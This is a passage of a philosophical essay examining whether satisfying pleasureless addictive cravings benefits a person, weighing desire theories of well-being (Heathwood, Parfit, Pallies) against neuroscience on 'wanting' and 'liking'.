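But habit explains absent-minded smoking better than it explains most addictions. A person who needs heroin may have to raise money, find a dealer and negotiate a purchase, and each step can present a new problem that a fixed routine would not solve. Some habit theorists add that an addictive habit has a "Must Do!" quality. Robinson and Berridge answer that this amounts to an intense motivation to take the drug. If so, people with addictions do desire the drug, and the counterexample to the desire theory still stands.

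Other researchers emphasize impaired self-control, which can result when the frontal brain regions that restrain urges work poorly. Robinson and Berridge agree that this contributes to addiction, but they think the urges themselves are the main problem. If a person instead gives in to a drug because her restraint is weak, her desire for it may be no stronger than an ordinary desire for chocolate. On the simple theory, the dose would then give her an ordinary benefit, which is much easier to believe than a huge one.

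### Choice and attachment

The psychologist Gene Heyman and other choice theorists hold that people with addictions choose drugs voluntarily, by weighing them against the alternatives. Some experimental evidence supports them. In *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, Heishman, Schuh and Schuster let opioid users work for either morphine or money. When the researchers raised the payment to $2 for each completed stretch of work, people worked less for the lowest dose that had previously motivated them, but not for the highest dose.

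If a person's alternatives are bad enough, a drug may be the best option she has, and it may do her real good by giving her some pleasure or an escape from misery. In that case the desire theory is right that she benefits. But her choice of the drug does not show how much good it does her. Robinson and Berridge accept that people with addictions make choices, but argue that excessive "wanting" distorts those choices. They compare addiction to starvation, in which food takes over a person's thoughts and dreams and becomes nearly irresistible, though she may still sometimes turn it down.

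Pickard also denies that cravings are irresistible. She thinks they have different explanations, and distinguishes cue-induced, goal-focused and attachment-based craving. The experiments on "wanting" mostly concern cue-induced craving, in which a reminder of the drug triggers the urge. For critics of the desire theory, this kind of craving is the best candidate for an intense desire for something that does the person little good.

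Goal-focused craving causes the desire theory little trouble. In this kind of craving, a person craves a drug because of something she expects it to do for her, such as dull her pain. If it does, she has gained something. If it does not, she has failed to get what she ultimately wanted, so a desire theorist need not say that the drug benefited her.

Attachment-based craving is harder to classify. A man may feel bound to a drug, as he might to a person, and want it in his life even when it gives him little pleasure. Someone who visits an old friend out of loyalty may not enjoy the visit much either, but few people would conclude that the friendship is worthless to him. A hedonist might, but anyone else needs a reason other than the lack of pleasure to think that satisfying the man's craving does him no good.

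### How common is the pure case?

The clearest counterexample would be someone who intensely craves a drug for its own sake and gets neither pleasure nor relief from it. The genetic study *Dopamine D1 Receptor Gene Variation Modulates Opioid Dependence Risk* gives a rough idea of how many people might fit that description. The researchers asked 396 people with opioid dependence how the drug had affected them once they had become dependent. Of these, 343 recalled some pleasure, including 210 who recalled frequent, high pleasure. The remaining 53, about 13 percent of the 396, said that the drug had no impact on them.

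Many of these people had learned to enjoy opioids. About two-thirds recalled that their first time taking the drug was not comfortable. This is the opposite of the popular picture, in which addiction begins with intense pleasure that then fades.

Thirteen percent is probably too high an estimate of how many people in the group fit the pure case. Some of the 53 may have kept taking opioids to prevent withdrawal, and some may have felt no great craving. All of them were relying on memory. The volunteers who worked for tiny doses of morphine or cocaine felt no pleasure from them, but they did not report a strong craving either. So the pure case seems to be rare.

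The argument against the desire theory could succeed even if people rarely want what they do not enjoy. The theory is a claim about what is good in itself for anyone, so one clear case would refute it, even an imaginary one such as Parfit's drug that never gives pleasure. But such cases are harder to judge if they are rare, because few readers will know of a real example.

The critic could instead use a more common case, such as a drinker who has come to want alcohol more over ten years but likes it just as much as before. This case is closer to the evidence, but the intuition against the theory is also weaker. It is easy to believe that a drug does not benefit someone who gets neither pleasure nor relief from it, but the drinker still enjoys her drink, and it is harder to be sure that it is no better for her now that she wants it more.

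## Is the trouble only that addiction does harm?

A desire theorist can agree that people are often worse off for satisfying a craving without giving up the theory. Satisfying it may be good in itself but bad overall because of what it leads to. Heathwood developed this reply in 2005 for other kinds of desire. In one of his cases, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river, unaware that it is polluted. If he drinks, he stops being thirsty but then falls ill, and the illness frustrates more desires than the drink satisfied. On the desire theory, whether drinking is bad for him overall depends on how his whole life would go if he drank, compared with how it would go if he did not. The life in which he stays thirsty for a while is better.

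To find out whether drinking is also bad in itself, Heathwood imagines both lives ending a few minutes after the man's decision, before any illness begins. If the man doesn't drink, he spends those minutes with a dry throat, longing for water. The life in which he drinks now seems better. Heathwood treats fear of the dentist's drill the same way. Avoiding the dentist is usually a mistake, but it would make sense for someone who was going to die right after the appointment whatever he did.

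The same reply covers much of what is bad about addiction, even if it has made a person indifferent to everything else. A woman who takes heroin may no longer care about her old friends, so losing them frustrates none of her desires. But if she had never taken heroin, she would have gone on caring about them and enjoying their company. Without those satisfactions, her life is worse than it would have been.

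However, Heathwood's test gives less support to the idea that satisfying a craving is good in itself. As he points out, the man who drinks also gets some enjoyment and relief from an annoying thirst. That may be why his last few minutes seem better. If a dose brought neither pleasure nor relief, it would be much less clear that a life ending a few minutes after it was better than one ending without it.

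The verdict on a whole life also depends on how strong the craving is. In an earlier example, a dose worth 9 led to frustrations worth 30. Suppose the person's craving grows from 9 to 40 and nothing else changes. The dose now leaves her 10 better off, so the theory implies that her more severe addiction has made the dose good for her. A desire theorist can rightly answer that a more severe addiction usually frustrates more of a person's other desires, but those frustrations might not grow as fast as the craving.

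### Cravings that vanish

On this theory, a dose benefits the user less if the craving ends when the dose begins. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century moral philosopher, observed that the things people want most may turn out to be "Dead Sea apples", which are "mere dust and ashes in the eating". Heathwood's example is a man who sees a gadget in a late-night infomercial and badly wants it until it arrives. Heathwood requires concurrence, meaning that the man must still want the gadget when he has it, so the gadget does not satisfy his desire or benefit him.

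If the man is still glad to have the gadget after it arrives, Heathwood thinks it does benefit him, even though clever marketing created his desire. So concurrence does not rule out a craving that lasts through the dose, as some of the cravings for L-dopa and alcohol described earlier seemed to. But a person who has just had a drink and wants more may want only the next drink. For the first drink to satisfy her desire in Heathwood's sense, she has to want that drink while she is having it.

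People are sometimes disappointed when they get something, even though they still want it. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, thinks that desire theorists can deal with disappointment partly by recognizing that some desires are conjunctive, or desires for two things together. For example, a man might want to smoke a cigarette and enjoy it. If he smokes it but doesn't enjoy it, that desire isn't satisfied.

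Heathwood makes a similar point about people who take a drug for the feeling it gives them and unexpectedly feel nothing. But he allows for exceptions, such as a recovering heroin addict who has come to find preparing and injecting the drug appealing in itself. Heathwood accepts that the ritual benefits the addict slightly, although the missing high and the addict's regret at giving in probably make the episode bad for him overall.

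These answers work for people who hope to enjoy the drug, but not for someone who correctly expects to feel nothing, craves it anyway, and still wants the dose while she is having it.

### Parfit's daily injection

Heathwood set aside Parfit's addiction case in a 2005 article, and that case is much harder to explain by pointing to overall harm. Parfit tells a person who accepts a summative theory that he is about to make her life better, then injects her with an addictive drug. From then on, she wakes up every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes very painful if she does not satisfy it within an hour. Parfit gives her ample supplies of the drug, so she has nothing to worry about. The injection and its aftereffects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and she spends the rest of each day as she did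 before.

The drug does not make her ill or cost her any money or friends. She would prefer not to be addicted, and this preference is frustrated for as long as the addiction lasts, but Parfit thinks this preference would probably be weaker than the cravings. She might dislike the thought of being addicted to anything, and she has to remember to carry the drug with her, which is a minor inconvenience. If the theory adds up her satisfied and frustrated desires, it seems to imply that Parfit has done her a favor.

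Suppose that the craving has a strength of 10 and her wish not to be addicted has a strength of 3. If each counts once a day, the balance for a year is:

365 × (10 − 3) = +2,555

Parfit finds it implausible that the addiction benefits her, and he adds that a person need not be a hedonist to agree. He concludes that a desire theory should count global desires instead of adding up particular satisfactions.

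### How long does each desire last?

The sum above ignores time. Heathwood's theory does not, because it counts how long a person goes on both wanting a thing and having it. He suggests treating a desire that lasts for a while as a series of very short desires, each with its own intensity. If each of them lasts a minute and the injection takes two minutes, the satisfied craving is worth 10 × 2 = 20. If the woman is awake for 16 hours, or 960 minutes, and wishes throughout that she were not addicted, the frustration is worth 3 × 960 = 2,880. Her balance for the day is:

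20 − 2,880 = −2,860

On this count, the summative theory implies that the addiction leaves her much worse off, which is consistent with Parfit's claim that it does not benefit her.

Oddly, Heathwood does not make this point in his 2020 essay on Parfit. He grants that the satisfied cravings would far outweigh the frustrated wish, and looks for other faults in the case. But he does appeal to how long a desire is frustrated when he discusses another of Parfit's examples, in which a person has an endless life that is barely worth living but would prefer fifty superb years. He notes that this person's wish for the other life would be continuously frustrated, and that the frustration would probably outweigh each day's small satisfactions. The same reasoning seems to apply to the woman who always regrets her addiction.

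A good reason to weight desires by time is that the result then does not depend on where one desire ends and the next begins. The craving comes in separate episodes, one each morning, but the wish not to be addicted does not, so counting the wish once a day is arbitrary. If it counted once an hour instead, it would be worth 16 × 3 = 48 a day, which is more than the craving's 10.

But weighting by time also has odd results. Mariqueo-Russell's *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* compares playing football for ninety minutes with reaching the summit of Mount Everest. If each short desire lasts a second, the football player satisfies 5,400 desires during the game, while the climber who wants only to reach the summit satisfies one. The climber would need to want the summit 5,400 times as strongly to benefit as much. The climber might benefit further by staying glad of the achievement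 for years, but not if the world ends just after the climb.

Mariqueo-Russell also objects to measuring the value of satisfying a desire by how strong the desire is when it is satisfied. A recovering addict may have strong but short-lived desires to return to drug use, and people tend not to identify with such desires. Mariqueo-Russell proposes that the value should depend instead on the desire's average strength and on how long the person has had it, with each extra minute adding less than the one before.

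This proposal does not settle Parfit's case either. Suppose that the value of satisfying or frustrating a desire is its average strength times the square root of its length in minutes, which is one way to make extra minutes add less. If each craving is a new desire that lasts two minutes, it is worth about 14, and a year of them is worth about 5,160. The wish not to be addicted is worth about 93 if it lasts for one waking day. If the woman forms a new wish each morning, the year's frustrations come to about 33,900 and outweigh the cravings. But if she has a single wish that lasts all year, it is worth only about 1,780, which is less than the cravings. The theory would need a rule for deciding whether a person's desire today is the same one she had yesterday or a new one.

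It is also unclear whether the woman wishes all day that she were not addicted. Mariqueo-Russell points out that most people want to keep their jobs even though they rarely feel this desire. If such dormant desires count at full strength, the figure of 2,880 is still correct. If only felt desires count, her wish matters much less. At 3 points a minute, she would have to feel it for nearly seven minutes a day to cancel out the 20 points from the injection.

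Even if Parfit accepts that the wish counts all day, he can restore his result by making the satisfied craving last longer. Suppose the drug comes from a patch, and the woman intensely wants to be receiving it for as long as the patch is on. After 288 minutes (just under five hours), the satisfied craving adds 2,880, as much as the frustrated wish subtracts. If she wears the patch all day and the craving never weakens, her daily balance is 9,600 − 2,880 = +6,720.

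The longer craving would be harder to fit into an otherwise unchanged day, because cravings tend to take over a person's attention. Five hours of intense craving would probably stop the woman from doing other things she wants to do. Parfit could stipulate that the craving stays in the background, like the desire to keep a job, but then it is less like a craving. Still, the patch shows that weighting by time does not remove the general problem. A theory that adds up satisfactions will imply that some pleasureless craving is good for a person if it is strong enough and lasts long enough.

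### Could she feel nothing?

In 2020 Heathwood argued that Parfit's case may be impossible. The case requires a person to want something very strongly, know that it is happening, and keep wanting it while it happens, yet get no pleasure from it. This is hard to imagine. Heathwood thinks that taking pleasure in something consists in wanting it while believing that one has it. If he is right, the woman cannot want the injection she is having without enjoying it.

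Parfit himself holds a similar view of pleasure. He thinks that quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive feeling in common, and that they are all pleasures because people want these experiences while they are having them. To support the matching account of pain, he cites drugs that stop people disliking their sensations without changing the sensations themselves. People would regard such drugs as effective painkillers. By his own account, an injection that the woman wants while she is having it should be pleasant, but he says that it is not.

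Parfit could avoid the inconsistency by supposing that the craving ends when the injection begins. But then the case would not be a counterexample to Heathwood's theory, because a craving that has ended cannot meet the concurrence requirement.

Alternatively, Parfit could say that the injection is not pleasant in the ordinary sense. He admits that his account stretches the word, and he discusses the example of Freud, who refused painkilling drugs near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. Parfit says it would be clearer not to call Freud's thinking pleasant, and to say only that his life went better because it went as he preferred. Similarly, the woman could want the injection without enjoying it in the ordinary sense. This makes the case consistent, but it also shows that satisfying a desire can seem valuable without pleasure. The critic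 of the desire theory now has to explain why Freud benefited from getting what he wanted and the woman does not. One difference is that thinking clearly seems worth wanting even if it hurts.

Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, gives another reason to doubt that satisfying a desire always brings pleasure. In the paper's example, Barbara is watching an unusual sport on television in a bar. She is depressed, without knowing it, and feels completely numb. She asks the bartender not to change the channel because she hopes she will begin to enjoy the game. He leaves it on, so she gets what she asked for but feels no pleasure. Smithies concludes that pleasure cannot be just wanting something and believing that one has it.

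Heathwood could reply that Barbara wants to keep watching only as a means to enjoying the game, and that she has not got that enjoyment. But it seems possible for a depressed man to want to be at his daughter's wedding for its own sake, know that he is there, and feel nothing. Heathwood could deny that the man has the kind of desire that matters for pleasure. Smithies warns that this answer risks making the theory trivial, if the relevant desires are just those that always bring pleasure when people think they have satisfied them. Parfit's case would then be impossible only because of how Heathwood had defined "desire".

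The experiments on "wanting" and "liking" appear to be a more direct test. The rats that kept returning to the electrified rod "wanted" to touch it, even though touching it gave them pain. If "wanting" is the attitude that the desire-based theory of pleasure refers to, the experiment is strong evidence against that theory. It is not quite conclusive, because a rat touching the rod may "want" only the next touch, just as a drinker may want only the next drink.

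But Heathwood says the link between pleasure and desire holds only when "desire" means finding something appealing, not merely being disposed to seek it. "Wanting" may not be a desire in that sense. Smithies holds that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when imagining it. He thinks rats with raised dopamine levels are probably driven to eat food they find disgusting without feeling any pleasure at the prospect. If so, in his view, they are motivated to eat the food but do not desire it.

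If "wanting" is not the attitude Heathwood has in mind, cases of "wanting" without "liking" do not refute his theory of pleasure. But the theory then gives no reason to think that Parfit's case is impossible. The critic can retell it with a woman who intensely "wants" her injection every morning, in the neuroscientists' sense. The desire theorist would then have to say that "wanting" is not the kind of desire that makes a person better off.

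### Addiction or a new favorite food?

Heathwood also thinks that Parfit should not call the woman an addict. He cites a psychology textbook that defines addiction by "significant distress or harm", and Parfit has removed both from the case. Heathwood adds that she does not need larger and larger doses and never has to worry about where the next one will come from. He suspects that the word "addiction" makes readers assume that something bad is happening to her.

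The word probably influences some readers, but the case can be told without it. Suppose a hypnotist gives a man a strong desire to touch his door frame every morning. He touches it, feels nothing, and gets on with his day. The story involves no drug or addiction, but it is still hard to believe that the hypnotist has improved the man's life. The bias Heathwood describes might explain why people think the injections make the woman worse off, but Parfit needs only the weaker claim that they do not make her better off.

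Heathwood compares the injections to a healthy food that a friend introduces you to. You love it, you come to crave it every day, and you can always get it. His examples are morning coffee and an apple a day. Most people would agree that the friend has done you a favor. If the woman enjoys her injections, Heathwood sees no important difference between what Parfit does to her and what the friend does to you.

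This comparison is convincing if the injections are pleasant, but it does not support the claim that satisfying a pleasureless craving benefits a person. People who love coffee usually enjoy the taste or the feeling of waking up. If a friend gave you an intense craving for coffee that had no taste and did not wake you up, it would be much less obvious that they had done you a favor, even if you could always get the coffee. The comparison with food therefore helps the desire theory only if Heathwood is right that the woman would enjoy her injections, or if he can show that her craving does not count if she does not enjoy them.

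The woman also wishes she did not have her craving, while most coffee drinkers are content to have theirs. Heathwood thinks her wish is irrational because the dependence is harmless, and he doubts that the wish should outweigh her stronger cravings. He imagines a person whose strict religious upbringing has left her with an aversion to innocent pleasures that she regularly receives. It would be best for her to get rid of the aversion, but if she can't, the next best thing is to enjoy the pleasures and put up with the aversion. But unlike this person, Parfit's woman has no pleasures to set against her frustrated desire. It is also not enough that the wish is weaker than the craving, because in Heathwood's own theory a weak wish that lasts all day can outweigh a strong craving that lasts two minutes.

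### Is it a gain to create a desire and satisfy it?

Even if the injection is good for the woman once she craves it, Parfit may not have benefited her by giving her the craving, just as he would not benefit her by giving her a debt and the money to pay it. The debt comparison fits his case well in one respect, because the craving becomes very painful after an hour and the injection prevents that pain.

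To see whether pain is all that matters, suppose instead that an unsatisfied craving simply fades after an hour. The woman might have a craving and satisfy it, have one and not satisfy it, or have none. If the craving has a strength of 10, and we ignore time, these outcomes are worth +10, −10 and 0 on the summative theory. Someone who thinks that satisfying a desire only avoids a loss would value them at 0, −10 and 0. On both views, she should take the injection once she has the craving, but only on the summative theory is she better off with a satisfied craving than with none.

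An example of Heathwood's suggests that creating and satisfying a desire is sometimes no gain. Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she overhears another visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one. She thinks about it and comes to want not to be eaten by a dinosaur. Her desire is satisfied at once, since dinosaurs are extinct. It is also very strong in one sense, since she would choose its satisfaction over almost anything else she wants that day. But her visit is no better for her than if she had not overheard the remark.

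Some new desires do seem to benefit people. Heathwood imagines that he has no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine and prefers his usual food, though it barely excites him. If he tried the new food, he would love it. Most people would say that trying it would be good for him, even though he does not yet want to.

A desire theorist might try to distinguish the injections from the new cuisine by judging each option by what the person wants beforehand. Parfit's woman does not want the craving, so giving it to her would not count as a benefit. But this rule also implies, wrongly, that the new cuisine would not benefit Heathwood. Parfit's example of a choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear* reveals another problem. Parfit might be glad of whichever he chose. If only the desires he ended up with counted, whichever evening he chose would be the better one. So a desire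 theory has to consider the desires he would have in each case.

Heathwood judges each possible life by the desires that the person would have in it. Suppose that a billionaire offers to move you to a new city, with new friends and a new career, none of which you want. You could never return to your old life or see your family again. But a drug would gradually make you want the new life and stop missing the old one, and you would satisfy far more of your desires. Heathwood accepts the implication that the new life would be better for you, although he would refuse the offer himself and does not think that refusing is irrational. Many people will find this hard to believe. If they are right, a large gain in desire satisfaction can fail to make a life better even when the new desires have nothing to do with addiction.

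According to Mariqueo-Russell, Daniel Pallies divides desires into attractions and aversions. This distinction might explain why some new desires benefit people and others do not. Getting something that attracts you is a gain, but missing it is not a loss. Suffering something you are averse to is a loss, but avoiding it is not a gain. Lois is only averse to being eaten by a dinosaur, so on this view she gains nothing when it doesn't happen. The new cuisine benefits Heathwood because it attracts him once he tries it.

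Whether an injection benefits Parfit's woman would then depend on whether she is attracted to the drug or averse to going without it. If she is only averse to going without it, the injections never take her above zero, and Parfit has not benefited her. Aversion fits the pain that begins after an hour, but it fits the first hour less well, when going without the drug is not yet painful. It also doesn't fit the incentive-sensitization theory very well, because in that theory the pull of a drug does not depend on withdrawal or distress. If that pull counts as an attraction in Pallies's sense, his distinction still implies that satisfying a pleasureless craving is a gain.

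## Is a craving the kind of desire that counts?

Whether satisfying a craving benefits a person may depend on what "wanting something" means. Heathwood discusses an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling in which a man longs to go for a walk, but then gets a note from a deeply depressed friend who relies on his company. He reluctantly goes to see the friend. He can truthfully say that he didn't want to go, but nobody forced him, so in another sense the visit must have been what he wanted most.

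Heathwood concludes that "desire" has two senses. In the behavioral sense, a person desires something if she is disposed to act to get it, and her strongest desire is for whatever she would choose over the alternatives. In the genuine-attraction sense, she desires something if she finds it appealing and views it with enthusiasm or pleasure, and the more it appeals to her, the stronger the desire. Gosling's man had a stronger behavioral desire to visit his friend, but only the walk attracted him. Heathwood proposes that only genuine-attraction desires bear on well-being.

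Heathwood has reasons for counting only genuine attraction that have nothing to do with addiction. Suppose two friends both secretly crave the last slice of pizza, and one lets the other have it because that seems right. She craves the slice all evening but never changes her mind. If behavioral desires count, giving up the slice was best for her, and it is hard to see how she made a sacrifice. If only genuine attraction counts, she gave up something that would have been good for her. Heathwood's proposal still counts some unselfish desires. If she is delighted to see her friend eat the slice, that benefits her too.

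### The man who turns on radios

A person can have a behavioral desire for something that has no appeal to them. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off. He argued that this state would give him no reason to turn radios on. Heathwood infers that turning them on would not benefit Quinn, since people have a reason to do what benefits them.

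Heathwood is inclined to think Parfit's addict is like the radio man. Parfit says her desire for the daily injection is extremely strong, but doesn't say whether it appeals to her. If she is merely disposed to take it, Heathwood's theory implies that Parfit has not benefited her by making her an addict. If it does appeal to her, Heathwood accepts that she benefits, as she would from a new food she came to love.

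However, the radio man is not a very good model of craving, because a craving takes over a person's attention. He seems more like Guthrie, who lit a cigarette without noticing. To see whether this difference matters, suppose that a silent radio fascinates the man. He can't take his eyes off it, loses track of conversations, and climbs over furniture to reach the switch. He expects no enjoyment from turning it on and feels none when he does. This is much closer to a sensitized craving, but it is still hard to believe that turning on the radio does him any good. If it doesn't, then Quinn's example does not depend on the man's being unmoved by radios, and a strong pull toward something does not seem to make it good for a person.

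### Wanting what seems worthless

Most desires respond to what a person believes. In an example from Holton and Berridge, someone who wants to visit St. Petersburg may lose the desire if she decides that the city is too Western and that Moscow would be better. But a person may crave a drug intensely even while believing that it is nasty, harmful and worthless in every respect.

Holton and Berridge explain this by asking how an animal with a varied diet might come to want the right foods. One possibility is that it forms beliefs about which foods are good for it and wants those foods as a means to what is good. But it could also do without the beliefs and form an intrinsic desire for each food directly. The more good a food had done it on average, the more it would want that food. This might be simpler, because the animal would not have to remember every meal. It would need to store only the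 average value of the food so far and n, the number of samples it had tried. If the next sample had a value of V, the average would change by:

(V − old average) / (n + 1)

Suppose an animal has eaten four berries with an average value of 4, and the fifth is worth 9. The average rises by (9 − 4) / 5 = 1, from 4 to 5. In Holton and Berridge's model, a signal corresponding to this change adjusts the animal's desire for whatever it is eating at the time. If later berries are all worth 5, the average and the desire stay the same.

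Holton and Berridge think that addictive drugs boost this signal artificially. Suppose each dose of a drug is still worth 5 but also adds 2 to the signal. After ten doses, the desire has grown from 5 to 25, although the drug is no better than before. The figures are invented, but they show how a desire could grow without any mistaken belief about the drug. Telling the person that the drug is not worth 25 would not remove the craving, because she may never have thought it was.

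The system can also attach desires to the wrong things. According to Holton and Berridge, pigeons peck at a lit piece of plastic that has signaled food or water, using an eating peck for food and a drinking peck for water. People addicted to cocaine may scrabble for white specks that are only sugar grains or pebbles. Some smokers would rather puff on nicotine-free cigarettes than receive nicotine through a vein.

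Holton and Berridge place cravings somewhere between desires and intentions. When people decide what to do, they usually weigh one desire against another. A craving instead leads directly to action unless the person uses self-control to stop it. In this respect, a craving resembles the radio man's disposition. But people usually feel their cravings, which also tend to crowd out other thoughts.

### Is "wanting" a desire at all?

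A desire theorist might answer that the "wanting" neuroscientists study is not a desire in the relevant sense. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies 2025) quotes a 2009 article in which Berridge calls it "only one type of wanting". Berridge adds that it is not the type people are most aware of in daily life, or the type philosophers have mostly discussed.

An ordinary desire has a goal that the person could state, such as finishing a degree. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that "wanting" depends less on such goals and more on cues. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* adds that "wanting" can be conscious or unconscious, and pleasant or not. Pallies thinks that "wanting" is best understood as a process in part of a person's mind, and that its relation to her desires is uncertain.

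*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes "wanting" even more modestly, as a conditioned tendency to approach rewards, and calls its separation from "liking" merely "apparent". If "wanting" is only a tendency to approach, it is at most a behavioral desire, and Heathwood can exclude it.

This reply works well for the volunteers who pressed a lever thousands of times for a dose of morphine they could not detect, but less well for someone who feels an intense craving. Even if "wanting" is only a process in part of her mind, she feels the craving it causes, and Holton and Berridge count that craving as an intrinsic desire. They even drop the quotation marks that Berridge normally puts around "wanting", which a footnote explains was Holton's preference.

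### Is a craving a kind of attraction?

Heathwood therefore has to say whether a person who craves a drug but gets no pleasure from it is genuinely attracted to it. If she is, the counterexample applies again, because his theory implies that the dose benefits her in proportion to her craving. If she is not, he has to explain why such a strong pull is not a genuine attraction.

There is some reason to think a craving is the kind of desire that counts, because "wanting" makes things attractive, as *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* notes. Heathwood himself says that genuine attraction certainly includes urges for things like water, sex or a cigarette.

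In one of Heathwood's examples, a smoker quits and has intense cravings almost constantly for a month. At every moment he most wants, in the behavioral sense, not to smoke, and he gets what he wants. But the month is miserable, and he would not want to repeat it. Heathwood says the man wants to smoke "badly, with gusto", while not smoking holds no real appeal for him. If an unrelated brain aneurysm killed him at the end of the month, he would have been better off smoking.

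This is a plausible account of the smoker, but it counts his cravings as genuine attractions. He may also expect to enjoy a cigarette, and Heathwood could say that this is why his cravings count. If they count only because they are intense, then an equally intense craving for a drug that gives no pleasure should count too.

The link Heathwood sees between desire and pleasure suggests a way to tell which cravings count. If a person always feels pleasure when she is genuinely attracted to something and knows she has it, then a craving that lasts through a dose that gives her no pleasure is not a genuine attraction. Satisfying it therefore does her no good.

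But linking attraction to pleasure in this way moves the desire theory toward hedonism. Whenever a person knew she had satisfied a relevant desire, she would also feel pleasure. The two theories would still differ about the experience machine, and about desires that a person satisfies without knowing it, if the desire theory counts those. But they would mostly agree that a dose of a drug brings no benefit if it brings no pleasure. Anyone who thinks getting what one wants can be good without pleasure would find this a large concession.

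Heathwood says that his argument for counting only genuine attraction does not depend on this link to pleasure. A desire theorist could instead define attraction by enthusiasm or gusto, but Pallies points out that these states are often pleasant. He adds that if "gusto" can also mean a bare urge, that kind of gusto does not make its object good for anyone. A desire theorist who disagrees must accept that satisfying a craving that is only a bare urge could benefit a person.

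Railton's resonance constraint, one of the main reasons for holding a desire theory, is also a reason to exclude bare urges. Kelley argues in *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?* that turning on radios fails this test because the radio man does not find it compelling or attractive. A craving may be compelling, but if a drug does not appeal to a person even while she is taking it, a theory on which it is very good for her seems just as alienating as one on which opera is very good for someone it bores.

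The same uncertainty affects the more common case of a drinker who comes to want alcohol more but likes it as much as before. Heathwood allows that a desire could be a single state with two strengths, one for how much it influences choice and another for how much its object appeals to the person. Suppose the influence of the drinker's desire rises from 5 to 10 while the appeal of the drink stays at 4. If only appeal matters, each drink is still worth 4 to her. But if part of a drink's appeal is that it holds her attention, its appeal will have grown too, and the theory will again overstate the benefit.

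Heathwood takes the idea of two strengths from David Hume, who distinguished a passion's influence on the will from its "violence", or how much it disturbs a person. Violence would be the wrong thing to measure in cases of addiction, because an intense craving can be very disturbing whether or not the drug is good for the person who craves it.

### Do cravings only create something to lose?

A desire theorist could instead accept that cravings affect well-being but deny that satisfying one is a gain. Pallies (2022) argues in *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* that some desires can harm people more than they can benefit them. For example, he strongly wants not to be covered in ants. If someone spilled a bucket of ants on him, he would be much worse off than a person who didn't mind ants. But on a day without ants, he is hardly better off than that person.

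His desire to appear on television is the other way around. He enjoys daydreaming about being interviewed, and it would be very good for him if it happened. But he is not upset that it probably never will, so he is hardly worse off than someone with no interest in television. He illustrates the contrast with rough figures, measured against not having the desire at all:

| Desire | If satisfied | If frustrated |
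|---|---:|---:|
| Not to be covered in ants | +1 | −5 |
| To appear on television | +5 | −1 |

The simple desire theory cannot explain this pattern. If the desire not to be covered in ants is stronger, satisfying it should bring a larger benefit than appearing on television. If the desire to be on television is stronger, frustrating it should do more harm than being covered in ants. Making all frustrations count for more than satisfactions would not help, because missing out on television would then be very bad too.

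Pallies explains the pattern by distinguishing attractions, which can only benefit a person, from aversions, which can only harm her. The desire not to be covered in ants is mostly an aversion, while the desire to be on television is mostly an attraction.

If a craving is mostly an aversion to going without the drug, a dose prevents a harm but adds nothing good. The smoker's month without cigarettes is still bad for him, and if he had only a month to live, he would still have been better off smoking. But smoking would not have made him better off than someone who had never craved cigarettes.

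Pallies ends the 2022 article, which does not discuss drugs, with a related point about Buddhism. Buddhist texts often attribute suffering to *taṇhā*, which he says is better translated as "craving" than as "desire". He takes the word to suggest a distinctly unpleasant kind of desire. If the warnings in these texts are about aversions, he thinks they are right, because getting rid of an aversion removes a possible harm and no possible benefit.

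Kelley argues that nothing is bad in itself for someone unless she has a negative attitude toward it. On this view, how bad a frustrated craving is depends on how much it bothers the person. If someone wants an expensive bottle of wine but is content with the cheaper one she is drinking, going without the expensive wine is not bad for her, although having it would be better. Similarly, someone who notices a craving, ignores it and doesn't mind missing the drug has lost nothing by going without.

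The main difficulty is still that people often seem drawn to a drug, not just bothered by its absence. Someone looking for specks of cocaine, for example, is pursuing the drug and may not feel he is escaping anything.

Pallies allows that a craving can involve both attraction and aversion. A hungry person in a restaurant may alternate between unpleasant thoughts about her hunger and pleasant thoughts about the food to come. Someone who craves a drug but takes no pleasure in the thought of it would have only the unpleasant thoughts. Parfit's addict has neither kind during the first hour of each morning. On Pallies's view, she is then neither attracted to the drug nor averse to going without it, but only because he explains both attitudes in terms of pleasure and displeasure. The appeal to aversion therefore still leaves open how closely the theory should link desire to pleasure.

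### Does she have to enjoy it?

Pallies makes the link to pleasure explicit in his own theory, hedonic subjectivism. He holds that a person's attitude toward something makes it good for her if and only if she is disposed to take pleasure in it. Taking pleasure in something means having a pleasant experience that represents it, and imagining it with pleasure is enough.

On this view, the thing itself is good for her as well as the pleasure, so the view is not hedonism. In one of his examples, a violinist delights in the idea of having an attentive audience, but becomes so absorbed in playing that she never learns whether anyone is listening. If people are listening, her life is going better for her, even though she would feel the same if they weren't.

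Pallies tests the theory on a variant of Parfit's case. An addict has an unlimited supply of a drug, which a device on his wrist releases into his blood when he presses a button. He gets no pleasure from the drug or from thinking about it, but he regularly has urges to take it, which quickly go away when he does. Pallies finds it implausible that satisfying these urges makes him better off than a similar person with no urges and no drug.

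This case is not an ideal test of Heathwood's theory, because the urge quickly goes away and so may not last long enough to meet his concurrence requirement. But the verdict seems just as plausible if the urge continues while the drug is entering the man's blood. Hedonic subjectivism also gives that verdict, because the man is not disposed to take pleasure in the drug.

Hedonic subjectivism gives a less welcome result for someone who enjoys thinking about a drug but not taking it. Suppose a man has happy daydreams about cocaine but now feels nothing when he takes it. Since the theory counts pleasure in imagining something, it seems to imply that taking the cocaine is good for him in itself. If he also hates being disappointed, that may count against taking it, but the daydreams still seem to count in favor. A stricter theory could avoid this result by requiring him to enjoy the cocaine while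 taking it.

Parfit suggested another combination at the end of his 1984 essay. He thought that a person's good might consist in doing or having something worthwhile, such as gaining knowledge or sharing love with someone, while strongly wanting it. Neither part would be enough alone, so a person would not benefit from knowledge she didn't care about or from getting something worthless that she badly wanted.

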